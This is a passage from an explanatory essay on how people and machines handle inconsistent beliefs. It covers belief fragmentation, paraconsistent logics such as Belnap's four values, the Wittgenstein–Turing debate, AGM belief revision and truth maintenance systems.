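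Cherniak describes the 138 beliefs as logically independent, but beliefs that are independent of one another can't conflict, so the number makes more sense as a count of the basic claims from which a person's beliefs are built. A truth table is also about the slowest way to check consistency. Engineers routinely check formulas with many thousands of basic claims, using programs that rule out huge blocks of rows at once. These programs are quick on many practical problems but extremely slow on some others. A famous conjecture in computer science implies that no method is fast on every problem of this kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists it among the field's open problems. The calculation therefore shows that checking every combination is impractical, but not that a mind with 138 beliefs must give up on consistency.

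### Keeping a bad source from spoiling the rest

Egan proposed another reason for compartments in a 2008 paper. According to Elga and Rayo, he suggested that a mind may be unable in practice to manage without compartments if its senses are fallible but sometimes produce beliefs immediately.

Suppose a man on an island without snakes sees a coil of rope in his shed and takes it for a snake. If all his beliefs formed one system, closed under implication, he would at once believe everything implied by a snake being in the shed, including that the island has snakes and that the guidebook is wrong to say it has none. If he keeps his beliefs in compartments, the mistaken belief can make him jump without changing his opinion of the guidebook, and he will probably correct it when he looks again.

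The same barrier delays the correction, since what he knows about the island doesn't stop him from jumping. Compartments are therefore useful only if something eventually compares their contents. This happens within seconds after a false alarm in a shed, but the historian needed a letter from a reader before comparing the two pages.

### A machine with compartments

Loosemore's critics pointed out that a machine doesn't have to be able to check every belief against every other, and engineers had already built one that couldn't. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing it down by hand, one statement at a time. As the collection grew, keeping all of it consistent became impractical, so its engineers divided it into contexts called microtheories. The statements in a microtheory share a set of assumptions and must be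 consistent with one another, but they may contradict statements in a different microtheory. For example, a microtheory about the real world can contain the statement that there are no vampires, while one about *Dracula* contains the statement that the Count is a vampire.

A person can rationally believe both that vampires don't exist and that they exist in a novel. Much of the apparent inconsistency in Cyc disappears once each claim includes the label of its microtheory. Lewis's beliefs had no such labels, and both of his maps were supposed to be maps of Princeton. Microtheories come closer to his case when they describe the same thing at different levels of detail, such as when one treats a table as solid and another as mostly empty space. Even then, an engineer can say what each one assumes and when to use it, which Lewis could not have done for his maps until he noticed his mistake.

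### Evidence from people

Psychologists have looked for inconsistent beliefs that last. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 undergraduates to judge 200 scientific statements true or false as fast as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, genetics and fractions. For some statements, a child's intuitions agree with science, as with "The moon revolves around the Earth". For others about the same relation, they conflict with science, as with "The Earth revolves around the sun". Although the students had studied science for years, they were slower and less accurate in all ten subjects on the statements where intuition and science conflict.

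Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that the early theories survive beside the scientific ones. This supports the view that learning something true doesn't automatically erase a false belief that conflicts with it. But their conclusion doesn't fit Lewis's model very well. On Nassau Street, Lewis pointed north without hesitating because he was using only one map. If the students hesitated because an old intuition got in the way, both theories were active at the same time. Alternatively, the old theory may no longer be a belief, only a habit of thought the students have to suppress.

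In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton seemed to find people who believed contradictory conspiracy theories. They asked 137 students how far they agreed with conspiracy theories about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. The more strongly students agreed that she had faked her own death, the more they tended to agree that someone had murdered her. In a second study, with 102 students, those who agreed more that Osama bin Laden was already dead before American forces raided his house also tended to agree more that he was still alive. The researchers attributed the second result to a more general belief that the authorities were hiding something, which made any unofficial story more attractive.

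However, a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both stories. Suppose ten people rate each story from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five give both stories a 1, and five give both a 3. The correlation is perfect, but nobody agrees with either story. In *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023), Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found that the correlations come largely from people who disbelieve both theories. Someone who strongly distrusts the official account may also think each rival has a chance of being right. Credences of 0.3 in murder and 0.3 in a faked death are coherent. These studies are therefore poor evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs.

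Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, draw on conditioning experiments. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, the experimenters ring the bell repeatedly but give no food, until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. The same thing happens in people, and the response can return after as many as 160 trials meant to extinguish it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the later training changed only the fragment in use in the second room and left another copy of the association intact.

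They explain the persistence of implicit bias, people's automatic associations with social groups, in the same way. Experimenters can reduce it, but it soon recovers, perhaps because their methods change only one of many copies of an association.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the dog may have learned that the bell means food in the first room but not in the second, which is consistent and true. A better test would be to look for opposite answers in the two rooms to a question whose answer can't depend on the room.

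Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory also differs from the view that all beliefs belong to a single web in its prediction about which beliefs are hardest to revise. If a mind with a single web avoids changes that would force many others, people should be least willing to revise their beliefs about arithmetic and logic, on which so much depends. If a mind keeps copies of a belief in separate fragments, the hardest belief to remove will be the one with the most copies. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people's most stubborn beliefs are in fact about themselves, such as the belief that one is a good person. A falsehood with many copies might therefore last even if it also had many connections, which Yudkowsky argues make falsehoods easy to detect.

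### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks the theory only redescribes what it is meant to explain. He doubts that fragments correspond to anything in the mind. Differences between memory systems can't mark the boundaries between fragments, even though memories of animals, for example, seem to depend on a different system from memories of tools. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that any creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus could bring some of these beliefs to mind and not others, although all belong to the same system. Whether a person recalls something depends on passing cues and on how recently she last thought of it, which vary from belief to belief.

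If a fragment is instead just a set of beliefs that are active together, Norby thinks the theory becomes trivial. The theory predicts that someone who believes a claim will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But on this account, a fragment is active when the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in it, so the theory predicts only that people act on a belief when they are disposed to. Psychologists might discover what makes a belief active, but then we could predict behavior from their discoveries alone, and talk of fragments would add nothing.

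Elga and Rayo answer that their tables are neutral about how the mind works inside, just as decision theory can assign someone a credence of one-third in rain without supposing that the number is written in her head. They also require the rows to be general enough to describe systematically what a person does. This partly answers the charge of triviality. If a visitor sees Lewis point across Nassau Street to indicate north, and his beliefs come in packages, she can predict that he will also say that the railway runs east-west and that the evening sun shines along the street. Those predictions could be false, and probably would be if Norby is right that each belief has its own cues, since Lewis would then often use one belief in a package without the others. How well the theory works therefore depends on how tightly beliefs cluster, which may differ between maps and octopuses.

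Norby also objects that the theory makes believing too easy. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. The listener knows the tooth isn't gold, but she goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In some circumstances she acts as if the tooth is gold, but she doesn't believe it is. Stalnaker calls this acceptance, and Norby says the theory can't distinguish it from belief.

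Elga and Rayo avoid the problem by rejecting the rule that a person believes whatever appears in some row of her table. They say she has a belief if the table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily expect of someone with that belief. The friend would tell a jeweller that the tooth wasn't gold, so she doesn't count as having the belief. Lewis acted on his belief about Nassau Street nearly every time he was there, so he may well count. Their answer makes belief a matter of degree and will leave some cases undecided.

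Compartments still have a practical drawback, because a person who has them will miss conclusions like the one Smith needed about his match. Cherniak replies that these lapses should not be judged one at a time. To never miss such a connection, Smith would have to search his whole memory before every decision, which would take too long even when he only needed to cross a road.

People can also reduce the harm by deliberately considering related beliefs together. Cherniak discusses experiments by the psychologist William McGuire, who found that simply asking people to state their opinions on related questions moved those opinions towards consistency. McGuire called this the Socratic effect.

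### Fragments and the preface

Fragmentation also offers an answer to the preface paradox. Cherniak pointed out that the number of beliefs matters. A person has far too many beliefs to compare them all, and they are probably inconsistent already. Adding the belief that some of them are false therefore does little harm, and that belief is very likely true.

A more recent answer, from 2025, is that the paradox never arises, because rationality never requires the historian to have inconsistent beliefs. The argument is that her beliefs either form a single system or they don't. If they don't, the requirement of consistency doesn't apply to her, because it applies only to single systems. If they do, she is like an ideal reasoner, with every claim in her book and all her grounds for it in view at once, so she has no more reason to expect a mistake than the author of a two-sentence book.

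The argument fails if her beliefs form a single system. As the previous section showed, even an ideal reasoner should expect mistakes in a long book based on fallible records. Defenders of the dilemma reply that if she had to take account of errors she has no sign of, nobody could know that there was still furniture in the room they had just left. But her earlier books give her evidence of an ordinary rate of error, while people who have just left a room usually have no evidence that a thief has emptied it.

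Supposing that the preface writer's beliefs are in fragments doesn't make her defence much more convincing. Her beliefs still cannot all be true, so they remain inconsistent even if she is excused from the consistency requirement. Fragmentation hid the conflict in Lewis's beliefs from him, but she describes hers in her own preface.

The size of the fragments is also a problem. If all her claims about canals are in one fragment, and each fragment is closed under implication, then while that fragment is active she believes that the whole book is free of mistakes, which Makinson's author never believed. Fragments small enough to avoid this would also keep her from combining a claim on page 12 with one on page 13. Cherniak's version is more plausible because it doesn't try to show that she is consistent. It explains why one more inconsistency does a finite mind so little harm.

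### What more computing power would change

Cherniak's argument from memory applies to minds that can use only a few beliefs at a time and can't search the rest. Cherniak himself says a mind without these limits is easy to imagine. A computer can find "dreamt" by scanning a dictionary and turn a phone book into a reverse phone book in moments. Such a machine would have much less reason to file its beliefs by subject.

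How much of the inconsistency would also disappear depends on how many beliefs each conflict involves. A million beliefs form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ trios. A machine that checked a trillion trios a second would finish in about 46 hours, so it could catch most inconsistencies like the cook's. But a million beliefs also form about 2.8 × 10⁵³ groups of ten, which would take the machine about 9 × 10³³ years to check at the same speed. It could do better by examining only the groups it judged relevant, as people do, but that judgement could be wrong. Even a conflict among three beliefs may take an extremely long proof to reveal.

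Greater speed helps even less with Cherniak's truth table. Each added basic claim doubles the number of rows, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so a machine a million times as fast as his could handle only about twenty more claims. Nor can any machine, however fast, test consistency in general, because no general test exists.

Egan's reason for compartments applies however fast a mind thinks. A fast mind with unreliable sources would draw more conclusions from each false report, and draw them sooner, so it might need compartments more than a slow one does. Alternatively, it could stop automatically believing its sources. A machine might record that its camera reports a snake in the shed, but give only 0.2 credence to there being one until it had looked again. It could then compare the report with everything else it knew, including what the guidebook says about the island,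 without first believing that the snake was there.

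## Reasoning on with a contradiction in place

Compartments limit the harm from contradictions that nobody has noticed. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a known contradiction need not do harm either, as long as people draw no conclusions from it. In 1939 he argued the point with the mathematician Alan Turing, who was attending his Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics.

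### A contradiction and a falling bridge

Wittgenstein and Turing started with the liar paradox. If a man says "I am lying", it seems to follow that he isn't, and from that it follows that he is. Wittgenstein's response was "Well, so what?" Turing replied that people usually take a contradiction as a sign that they have done something wrong, but that here nobody can find the mistake. Wittgenstein thought there wasn't one. In his view, the sentence has no use, and anyone who worries about it can decide to infer nothing from it.

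Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, attributes two objections to Turing. The first is that banning inferences from contradictions would not be enough, because people could still derive any statement by another route. The proof about the milk and the racehorse does this without ever using "P and not-P" as a single premise, and each of its steps looks harmless. The second is that a contradiction can do damage once people apply the system that contains it. For example, clerks might use a system of calculation to design a bridge, and someone might find a contradiction in the system only after the bridge falls. Turing mentioned Frege's logic, in which Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction by asking whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. Turing said that someone who multiplied in Frege's system could use Russell's paradox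 to get a wrong answer.

Wittgenstein answered that bridges fall because engineers have a law of nature wrong or because someone has miscalculated. The philosopher Charles Chihara later objected that Wittgenstein had missed a third possibility, in which the engineers have the right physics and follow their rules correctly, but the rules themselves are bad, so they could recheck everything and find no mistake.

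Matthíasson thinks Chihara has forgotten Wittgenstein's advice not to draw conclusions from a contradiction. If the engineers' rules forbid this, anyone who does it has miscalculated, and a careful enough check will show where. If the system instead yields a false law, such as "force does not equal mass times acceleration", the bridge falls because the law is false, and a consistent system with the same law would be just as dangerous.

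This account explains well why the bridge falls, but it leaves out what Turing said about contradictions as signs. Suppose one clerk calculates that a girder can bear 446 tonnes and another, using the same system, gets 557. Engineers who compare the figures can know before anyone crosses the bridge that at least one is wrong. They would get no such warning from a false law that was consistent. If nobody compares the figures, Wittgenstein's advice is useless, because people can't avoid drawing conclusions from a contradiction they haven't noticed, so they need rules that limit the harm whether or not anyone notices it.

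Logicians have since devised many such rules. Hewitt's *"Hidden" contradictions* (2013) quotes Wittgenstein's prediction that people would one day study calculi containing contradictions and be proud of having freed themselves from consistency. Mathematicians have now developed inconsistent versions of arithmetic, set theory and geometry.

### A database with conflicting reports

In "How a Computer Should Think" (1977), the American logician Nuel Belnap described one of the best-known paraconsistent logics, which reject explosion. He was considering a machine that answers questions by drawing inferences from stored information. Such a machine may have several sources, some of them unreliable, and Belnap didn't want a small inconsistency in its data to produce irrelevant answers.

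Suppose two flatmates keep a household database. One enters that the milk is in the fridge, and the other enters that it isn't. Belnap's machine gives each statement one of four values, depending on what people have entered.

| Value of P | What people have told the machine | Value of not-P |
|---|---|---|
| True | Only that P is true | False |
| False | Only that P is false | True |
| Both | That P is true and that P is false | Both |
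| Neither | Nothing about P | Neither |

The statement about the milk gets the value "both". This value describes the reports, so neither flatmate has to think the milk is really in two conditions at once.

For "P or Q", the machine has a report of truth if it has one for at least one part. It has a report of falsehood only if it has one for each part. These rules give the following table, with P's value down the side and Q's along the top.

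| P or Q | True | False | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | True | True | True |
| **False** | True | False | Both | Neither |
| **Both** | True | Both | Both | True |
| **Neither** | True | Neither | True | Neither |

When P is "both" and Q is "neither", "P or Q" is "true". People have told the machine that P is true and that P is false, but nothing about Q. The report that P is true is enough to mark "P or Q" as true. Marking it as false too would require a report that Q is false, and the machine has none.

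An argument is valid in this logic if its conclusion has a report of truth, making it "true" or "both", whenever all its premises do. Let P, about the milk, be "both", and let Q, about the neighbour's racehorse, be "false". The step from P to "P or Q" is valid, and the table makes "P or Q" "both". Not-P is also "both", but Q has no report of truth. The proof therefore fails at its last step, from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, which logicians call disjunctive syllogism. That step works only if the report that P is false cancels the report that P is true, and Belnap's database keeps both reports.

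This also answers Turing's objection about other routes. Belnap's rules remove one of the harmless-looking steps, so the conclusion about the racehorse can't be derived even if nobody knows that the flatmates disagree.

Larger systems may need more than four values. If one computer reports that a statement is "true" and another reports that it is "both", the server that collects their reports needs additional values to record what it has received (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Truth Values*). *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) adds a fifth value for statements whose truth nobody can know. Adding values won't settle whether the flatmates should buy milk, so they still have to look in the fridge or decide whom to trust.

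### Using only the consistent parts

In *On inference from inconsistent premisses* (1970), Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor instead keep classical logic but restrict which beliefs a person may use together. Their basic unit is a maximal consistent subset, a consistent part of someone's beliefs that would become inconsistent if she added any of the rest. The cook's three beliefs about eggs have three such subsets.

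1. She is a great cook, and great cooks never overcook eggs. These imply that she hasn't overcooked the eggs.
2. She is a great cook, and she has overcooked the eggs. These imply that great cooks sometimes overcook eggs.
3. Great cooks never overcook eggs, and she has overcooked the eggs. These imply that she isn't a great cook.

If she accepts whatever follows from at least one part, she accepts all three original beliefs and the negation of each. If she accepts only what follows from every part, she loses all three, but she can still say at least two of them are true. Her beliefs about unrelated matters, such as who lives next door, belong to every part, so she keeps them.

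Rescher and Manor thought that accepting whatever follows from any one part allows too many conclusions and that requiring every part to agree allows too few, so they let a person prefer some parts to others. If the cook trusts her eyes, she can set aside the part that leaves out the overcooked eggs. Both remaining parts imply that the eggs are overcooked, so she accepts this and suspends judgement about her cooking and about great cooks.

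The results depend on how she words her beliefs. If she holds "I am a great cook and my stove runs on gas" as a single belief, any part of her beliefs that leaves out her cooking also leaves out the stove, although nothing has cast doubt on the stove running on gas.

The method also does badly with the preface paradox. Suppose the historian's book makes 459 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and she believes that at least one is false. Each maximal part leaves out one of her 460 beliefs, so every part implies that the book contains at most one mistake. The probability of that is only about 6 per cent. Using the method amounts to estimating how much is wrong by the smallest change that would restore consistency, which is reasonable for the cook's three beliefs but not for a long book.

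### How the early calculus worked

Defenders of paraconsistent reasoning often point out that scientists have done well with theories that seem inconsistent. A favourite example is the calculus that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed in the seventeenth century. It used infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary number but not zero.

A stone dropped from a bridge falls about 5t² metres in t seconds. To find its speed after 2 seconds, an early user of calculus would work out how far it falls in the next tiny interval ε and divide that distance by ε.

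1. In 2 + ε seconds it falls 5(2 + ε)² = 20 + 20ε + 5ε² metres.
2. In the first 2 seconds it falls 20 metres, so during the interval it falls 20ε + 5ε² metres.
3. Dividing by ε gives a speed of 20 + 5ε metres per second.
4. Ignoring ε, because it is so small, gives 20 metres per second.

The answer is right, but line 3 is allowed only if ε isn't zero, and line 4 gives exactly 20 only if ε is zero. The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this way of reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734). In *Is science inconsistent?*, Bueno and Vickers (2014) count his charge among the early landmarks in the history of inconsistency in science.

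In *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004), Bryson Brown and Graham Priest reconstruct the method by splitting the information into consistent chunks and limiting what passes between them. In one chunk ε is not zero, so the division is legitimate and gives a speed of 20 + 5ε. Only that equation passes to the other chunk, where ε is zero and the speed comes out as 20. Because the claim that ε isn't zero does not pass with it, neither chunk contains a contradiction.

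The chunks resemble Lewis's two maps of Princeton, except that here results are meant to cross from one to the other. What may cross must be limited, because if "ε = 0" could pass back into the chunk that allows division by ε, a mathematician could write 1 × ε = 2 × ε, since both sides are zero, then divide by ε and conclude that 1 = 2.

A modern logician can choose these limits knowing which answers are correct, whereas Newton's contemporaries could only go by what had worked so far. Heyninck and Heeffer, in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, find conceptual and technical faults in the reconstruction. They propose a logic that lets formulas pass between chunks on the assumption that doing so causes no inconsistency.

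Benham, Mortensen and Priest apply the same method to the delta function that the physicist Paul Dirac used in quantum mechanics. The function is zero everywhere except at one point, yet the area under it is 1, which is impossible for an ordinary function. An apparently consistent theory of the delta function came thirty years later and was considerably more complicated.

### Whether scientists believed the contradiction

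The philosopher of science Peter Vickers doubts that these theories were inconsistent in any important way. In *Understanding Inconsistent Science* (2013), he examines eight supposed examples and concludes that many cannot sensibly be called inconsistent, and that most of the others reveal little about how science works. Muller (2014) reviews these findings in *The slaying of the iMongers*, mostly with approval.

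Vickers separates the method of the calculus from its foundations. The method always gave a single, correct answer, so it is unclear what calling it inconsistent would mean. As for the foundations, both Newton and Leibniz regarded infinitesimals as convenient fictions. Newton wrote about limits, and Leibniz about differences that get smaller without end. On this account, neither believed that some number ε was both zero and not zero. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, another popular example, contradicted the classical theory of electricity and magnetism. That theory implied that orbiting electrons should give off radiation, but Bohr had given up that implication for atoms.

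If Vickers is right, the calculus is not a case of rational inconsistent belief, but it is still a case of successful reasoning from assumptions that cannot all be true. Vickers uses it to illustrate how little some inconsistency in a scientist's thinking can matter while the results are good. In *Theory flexibility* (2014), he treats the question of whether a theory is inconsistent as a bad one, or at least an unimportant one.

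One of his eight examples fits Wittgenstein's idea of a hidden contradiction much better. In 1895, more than two hundred years after Newton published his theory of gravity, the astronomer Hugo Seeliger pointed out that in an infinite universe evenly filled with matter, the total pull on an object depends on how one adds up the individual pulls. Similarly, the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … gives 0 when grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, but 1 when grouped as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − …. Muller says the contradiction stayed hidden partly because there was no scientific cosmology at the time, so nobody had asked about the total. Engineers could safely use Newton's theory because they didn't need that total to design bridges.

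### Priest's true contradictions

Belnap's machine stores conflicting reports without anyone supposing that both are right. Priest goes further and thinks that some contradictions are true and that a rational person may believe them. This view is called dialetheism, and Bromand attributes a form of it to Wittgenstein.

Priest's best-known example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If it is true, then it is false. If it is false, then things are as it says, so it is true. Both steps use the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says, and Priest thinks this principle is better supported than the attempts to restrict it. One such attempt treats the liar sentence as neither true nor false, but the problem returns with "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is neither true nor false, it isn't true, which is what it says, so it is true after all. Priest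 concludes that the liar sentence is both true and false.

He thinks consistency counts in a theory's favour, but so do simplicity and how much the theory explains, and sometimes an inconsistent theory is the best overall. He also thinks true contradictions are rare, so a person who finds conflicting reports about the milk in a fridge should assume that one of them is wrong.

A critic may ask how anyone could disagree with Priest, since he might accept their denial of his claim and still keep the claim. Priest answers that rejecting a claim is different from accepting its negation. On his view, a person can accept both P and not-P, but cannot rationally both accept and reject P.

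The historian's example does not support Priest's view, because she thinks one of her beliefs is false and would correct it if she knew which, whereas Priest thinks his two beliefs about the liar sentence need no correction. His argument depends on whether the simple principle about truth deserves more trust than the principle that nothing is both true and false. Most philosophers trust the second principle more, and they can reasonably treat the liar paradox as an unsolved problem.

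### What people lose without disjunctive syllogism

The main objection to paraconsistent logics like Belnap's is that they give up disjunctive syllogism, which ordinary reasoning needs. Suppose an electrician knows that the fault is in the plug or the fuse. She tests the plug, finds nothing wrong with it, and replaces the fuse. If disjunctive syllogism is invalid, she seems to have no right to conclude that the fault is in the fuse.

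Classical logic treats "if P then Q" as meaning "not-P or Q", so inferring Q from P and "if P then Q" is a form of disjunctive syllogism. A reasoner who gives up disjunctive syllogism while reading "if" this way therefore also loses the simplest rule for conditionals.

Defenders reply that the step fails only when P is contradictory. In Belnap's table, if "P or Q" and "not P" are both reported true, then either Q is reported true too, or P has the value "both". So the electrician can always validly conclude that the fault is in the fuse or that her information about the plug is contradictory. If she sees no sign of a contradiction about the plug, she can replace the fuse.

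The Belgian logician Diderik Batens developed adaptive logics to make this reply precise. A reasoner uses disjunctive syllogism on the condition that P isn't contradictory, and withdraws the conclusion if a contradiction about P later appears. Batens's *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms* shows that such logics can also reproduce the methods based on maximal consistent subsets.

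The reply works for the electrician, but it makes the disagreement smaller than it first appeared. A classical reasoner also uses disjunctive syllogism until she finds a contradiction, and then takes back some of her conclusions. The main difference from Batens's reasoner is that she has to change her premises before she can safely continue.

The defence also needs the assumption that the plug is free of contradiction, which Belnap's "and", "or" and "not" cannot express. Adding "not both P and not-P" does not rule out a contradiction, because if P is "both", that statement is "both" as well, and so is still reported true. The assumption has to come from the person using the logic, or from a rule such as Batens's.

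Dialetheists have looked for a different "if" that allows Q to follow from P and "if P then Q", but this leads to Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry. An example is the sentence "If this sentence is true, the neighbour owns a racehorse." Suppose it is true. Then what it says holds, and since it is true, the neighbour owns a racehorse. This shows that if the sentence is true, he owns one, which is what the sentence says. So the sentence is true, and he owns a racehorse. The argument never uses "not", so rejecting explosion doesn't stop it. Anyone who keeps Priest's principle about truth must also weaken the ordinary rules for "if".

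### How much the case for consistency rests on explosion

Like Harman's denial of closure, Belnap's logic blocks the argument that a person with inconsistent beliefs would have to believe everything. Loosemore's claim about contradictions in logical machines also wouldn't apply to a machine that used Belnap's rules.

The betting and accuracy arguments don't need explosion, but they assume that exactly one of P and not-P is true. If the commuter's train could be both late and not late, both of her tickets might pay out, and £1.20 might not be too much for the pair. Few people would doubt the assumption for trains, and the arguments' bigger limitation is still that they allow full beliefs like the historian's.

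The error in Yudkowsky's example, 222 + 222 = 555, also spreads without explosion, by ordinary arithmetic. This involves no "or" or "not", so Belnap's logic would not stop it. A machine might still confine the false sum to a separate chunk.

So the argument that full beliefs must be consistent as a whole rests mostly on explosion, but the argument against any particular contradiction depends on it much less. Without explosion, the harm from a contradiction depends on what people do with the beliefs involved. The false sum would affect almost every calculation, while the liar paradox affects almost nothing. The historian can go on writing about tolls and lock-keepers while pages 12 and 80 give different opening dates for the canal, but she shouldn't work out how long it took to pay for itself until she knows when it opened.

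## Finding and removing the belief at fault

To settle when the canal opened, the historian has to change something she believes. Theorists of belief revision say she should change as little as possible. She should find the beliefs that produce the conflict, give up the one she can best do without, and leave the rest of her book alone. It is difficult to work out which belief she can best do without.

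### Adding and removing beliefs

The dominant theory, the AGM model, grew partly out of the study of law. David Makinson, who had published the preface paradox in 1965, worked with Carlos Alchourrón on how legal codes change, while Peter Gärdenfors was studying conditional statements. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson 1985) combined their work. The model represents a person's beliefs as a closed set of sentences, K, meaning that K contains everything its members imply. Nobody draws all those conclusions, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing.

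The model has three operations.

- Expansion, K + P, adds P and whatever follows from P and K together. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ P, removes P, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply P.
- Revision, K * P, adds P and removes whatever would conflict with it.

Revision combines contraction and expansion by a rule called the Levi identity: K * P = (K ÷ not-P) + P. To come to believe P, a person first gives up not-P and then adds P. If she added P while K still contained not-P, explosion would put every sentence into K. The same set results from any inconsistency, so she couldn't tell from it what she had believed before.

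Suppose the historian finds a toll ledger in the archive that proves a barge did travel the canal's full length in 1775. Call this B. She also has these two beliefs.

- D: the canal opened in 1777.
- R: no barge travelled the full length before the canal opened.

D and R together imply not-B. She must give up not-B before she can add B, so she cannot keep both D and R. She could drop D and conclude that the canal had opened by 1775, or drop R and conclude that the company let a barge through before the official opening. Both repairs leave her consistent, and D and R play the same part in the inference, so there is no logical reason to prefer one.

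If K is a closed set, she gets an absurd result by just picking one of the largest parts of K that don't imply not-B, which are close relatives of Rescher and Manor's maximal consistent subsets. Let Q be "the neighbour owns a racehorse", about which she has no opinion. Because K contains not-B, it also contains "not-B or Q" and "not-B or not-Q". She can't keep both, since together they imply not-B, but a largest part must keep one. When she then adds B, the one she kept gives her either Q or not-Q. She would therefore form an opinion about the racehorse, and about everything else, because of a toll ledger.

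The opposite policy is to keep only what all of these largest parts have in common. But then, after adding B, she would believe only B and its consequences, and would no longer know the name of the canal. Alchourrón and his colleagues proposed a policy between these two, partial meet contraction, in which she selects the best of the largest parts and keeps whatever the selected ones share. If she thinks the part with D and the part with R are equally good, she can select both and suspend judgement on D and R, while still believing that one of them is true.

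The AGM rules permit this middle course but do not require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who threw away all her old beliefs whenever new information conflicted with them would satisfy every basic AGM rule for revision. Requiring consistency is therefore not enough to keep repairs local, so Rohit Parikh and others have added a condition of relevance. It divides a person's beliefs into parts that share no vocabulary, such as beliefs about canals and beliefs about cooking, and protects the parts whose terms don't appear in the new information.

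### What to give up last

Gärdenfors proposed that people choose between repairs using an ordering of their beliefs, which he called epistemic entrenchment. Beliefs that are more useful in inquiry or deliberation are more entrenched, and people give up the least entrenched beliefs first. For example, laws of nature explain a great deal, so people should usually keep them and give up an isolated fact instead.

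The ordering must meet some logical conditions. If P implies Q, then Q must be at least as entrenched as P, because nobody can give up Q and consistently keep P. A conjunction is only as entrenched as its weaker part. Under the rule for contraction, D survives the loss of not-B if "not-B or D" is more entrenched than not-B. Here, "not-B or D" amounts to "if a barge made that trip, the canal still opened in 1777", so the historian keeps the date if she holds this conditional more firmly than she held the belief that no barge made the trip.

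None of these conditions determines whether she should trust D more than R. Perhaps the date comes from a plaque that the town put up a century later, while R comes from the company's own rules about tolls. She would then have good reason to give up the date, but only because of what she knows about plaques and companies. She has to make that judgement herself, and the ordering then records it and ensures that she applies it consistently.

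### Closed sets and finite lists

A closed set treats trivial consequences as beliefs in their own right. In the model, anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also believes that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson helped develop an alternative in which a person revises a belief base, a list of the beliefs she holds independently, and derives the rest from it.

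The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two men, Abe and Bob. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same conclusions follow from both men's beliefs, so their closed sets are identical. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A theory of closed sets can describe this only by giving the two men different rules for choosing which beliefs to keep.

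Belief bases also suit someone who has already contradicted herself. Before the historian went to the archive, she believed D, R and B, which cannot all be true. A closed set containing all three would have contained every sentence, leaving nothing for the AGM model to repair. A belief base lists them as three separate beliefs, so she can restore consistency by dropping one, an operation Hansson calls consolidation.

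A base also lets her reject new information. She can add a report to her list, notice the conflict, and then remove the report if she judges it the weakest item. AGM revision requires her to accept all new information, which is reasonable for a toll ledger but much less so for a rumour in the pub.

Neither approach, as described so far, keeps track of where beliefs came from. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells the reader that Cleopatra did have a child. In the AGM model, the reader then regains the beliefs about the son and the daughter as well. This follows from a rule called recovery, under which anyone who removes a belief and then restores it regains everything they lost. The closed set had contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son",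 which follows from her having had a son, and the rule keeps that conditional when the belief about the son is removed. Contraction on a base avoids this because the conditional was never on the list. But someone still has to know that both beliefs came from the novel to remove the right ones.

### Programs that record their grounds

Computer scientists dealt with this problem by having programs store the reasons for each conclusion. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside another program, the problem solver. The problem solver draws conclusions, and the truth maintenance system records what each conclusion depends on and determines which ones are currently supported.

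Suppose a program is planning a boat trip from a guidebook and a sign beside the canal. It assumes each is accurate unless it has evidence otherwise. According to the guidebook, the lock closes at eight and long boats need a permit. According to the sign, the lock closes at six and only the pub sells permits. De Kleer (1986) outlines Doyle's method in *An Assumption-based TMS*, and the outline applies to this case as follows.

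1. The program records "the lock closes at eight" with the guidebook's accuracy as its ground, and "the lock closes at six" with the sign's accuracy as its ground.
2. It records "a long boat must stop at the pub" with both as grounds.
3. The problem solver marks the two closing times as contradictory.
4. The system follows the recorded grounds back until it reaches the assumptions behind the contradiction, which are that the guidebook and the sign are accurate.
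5. It picks one of these as the culprit, say the guidebook, and records a reason for thinking the guidebook inaccurate.
6. It withdraws whatever now lacks support, which is the closing time of eight and the stop at the pub. Conclusions about the weather or the price of diesel stay.

The program keeps a record of the grounds, so if it later finds that the sign was a prank, it can bring back the conclusions from the guidebook without working them out again.

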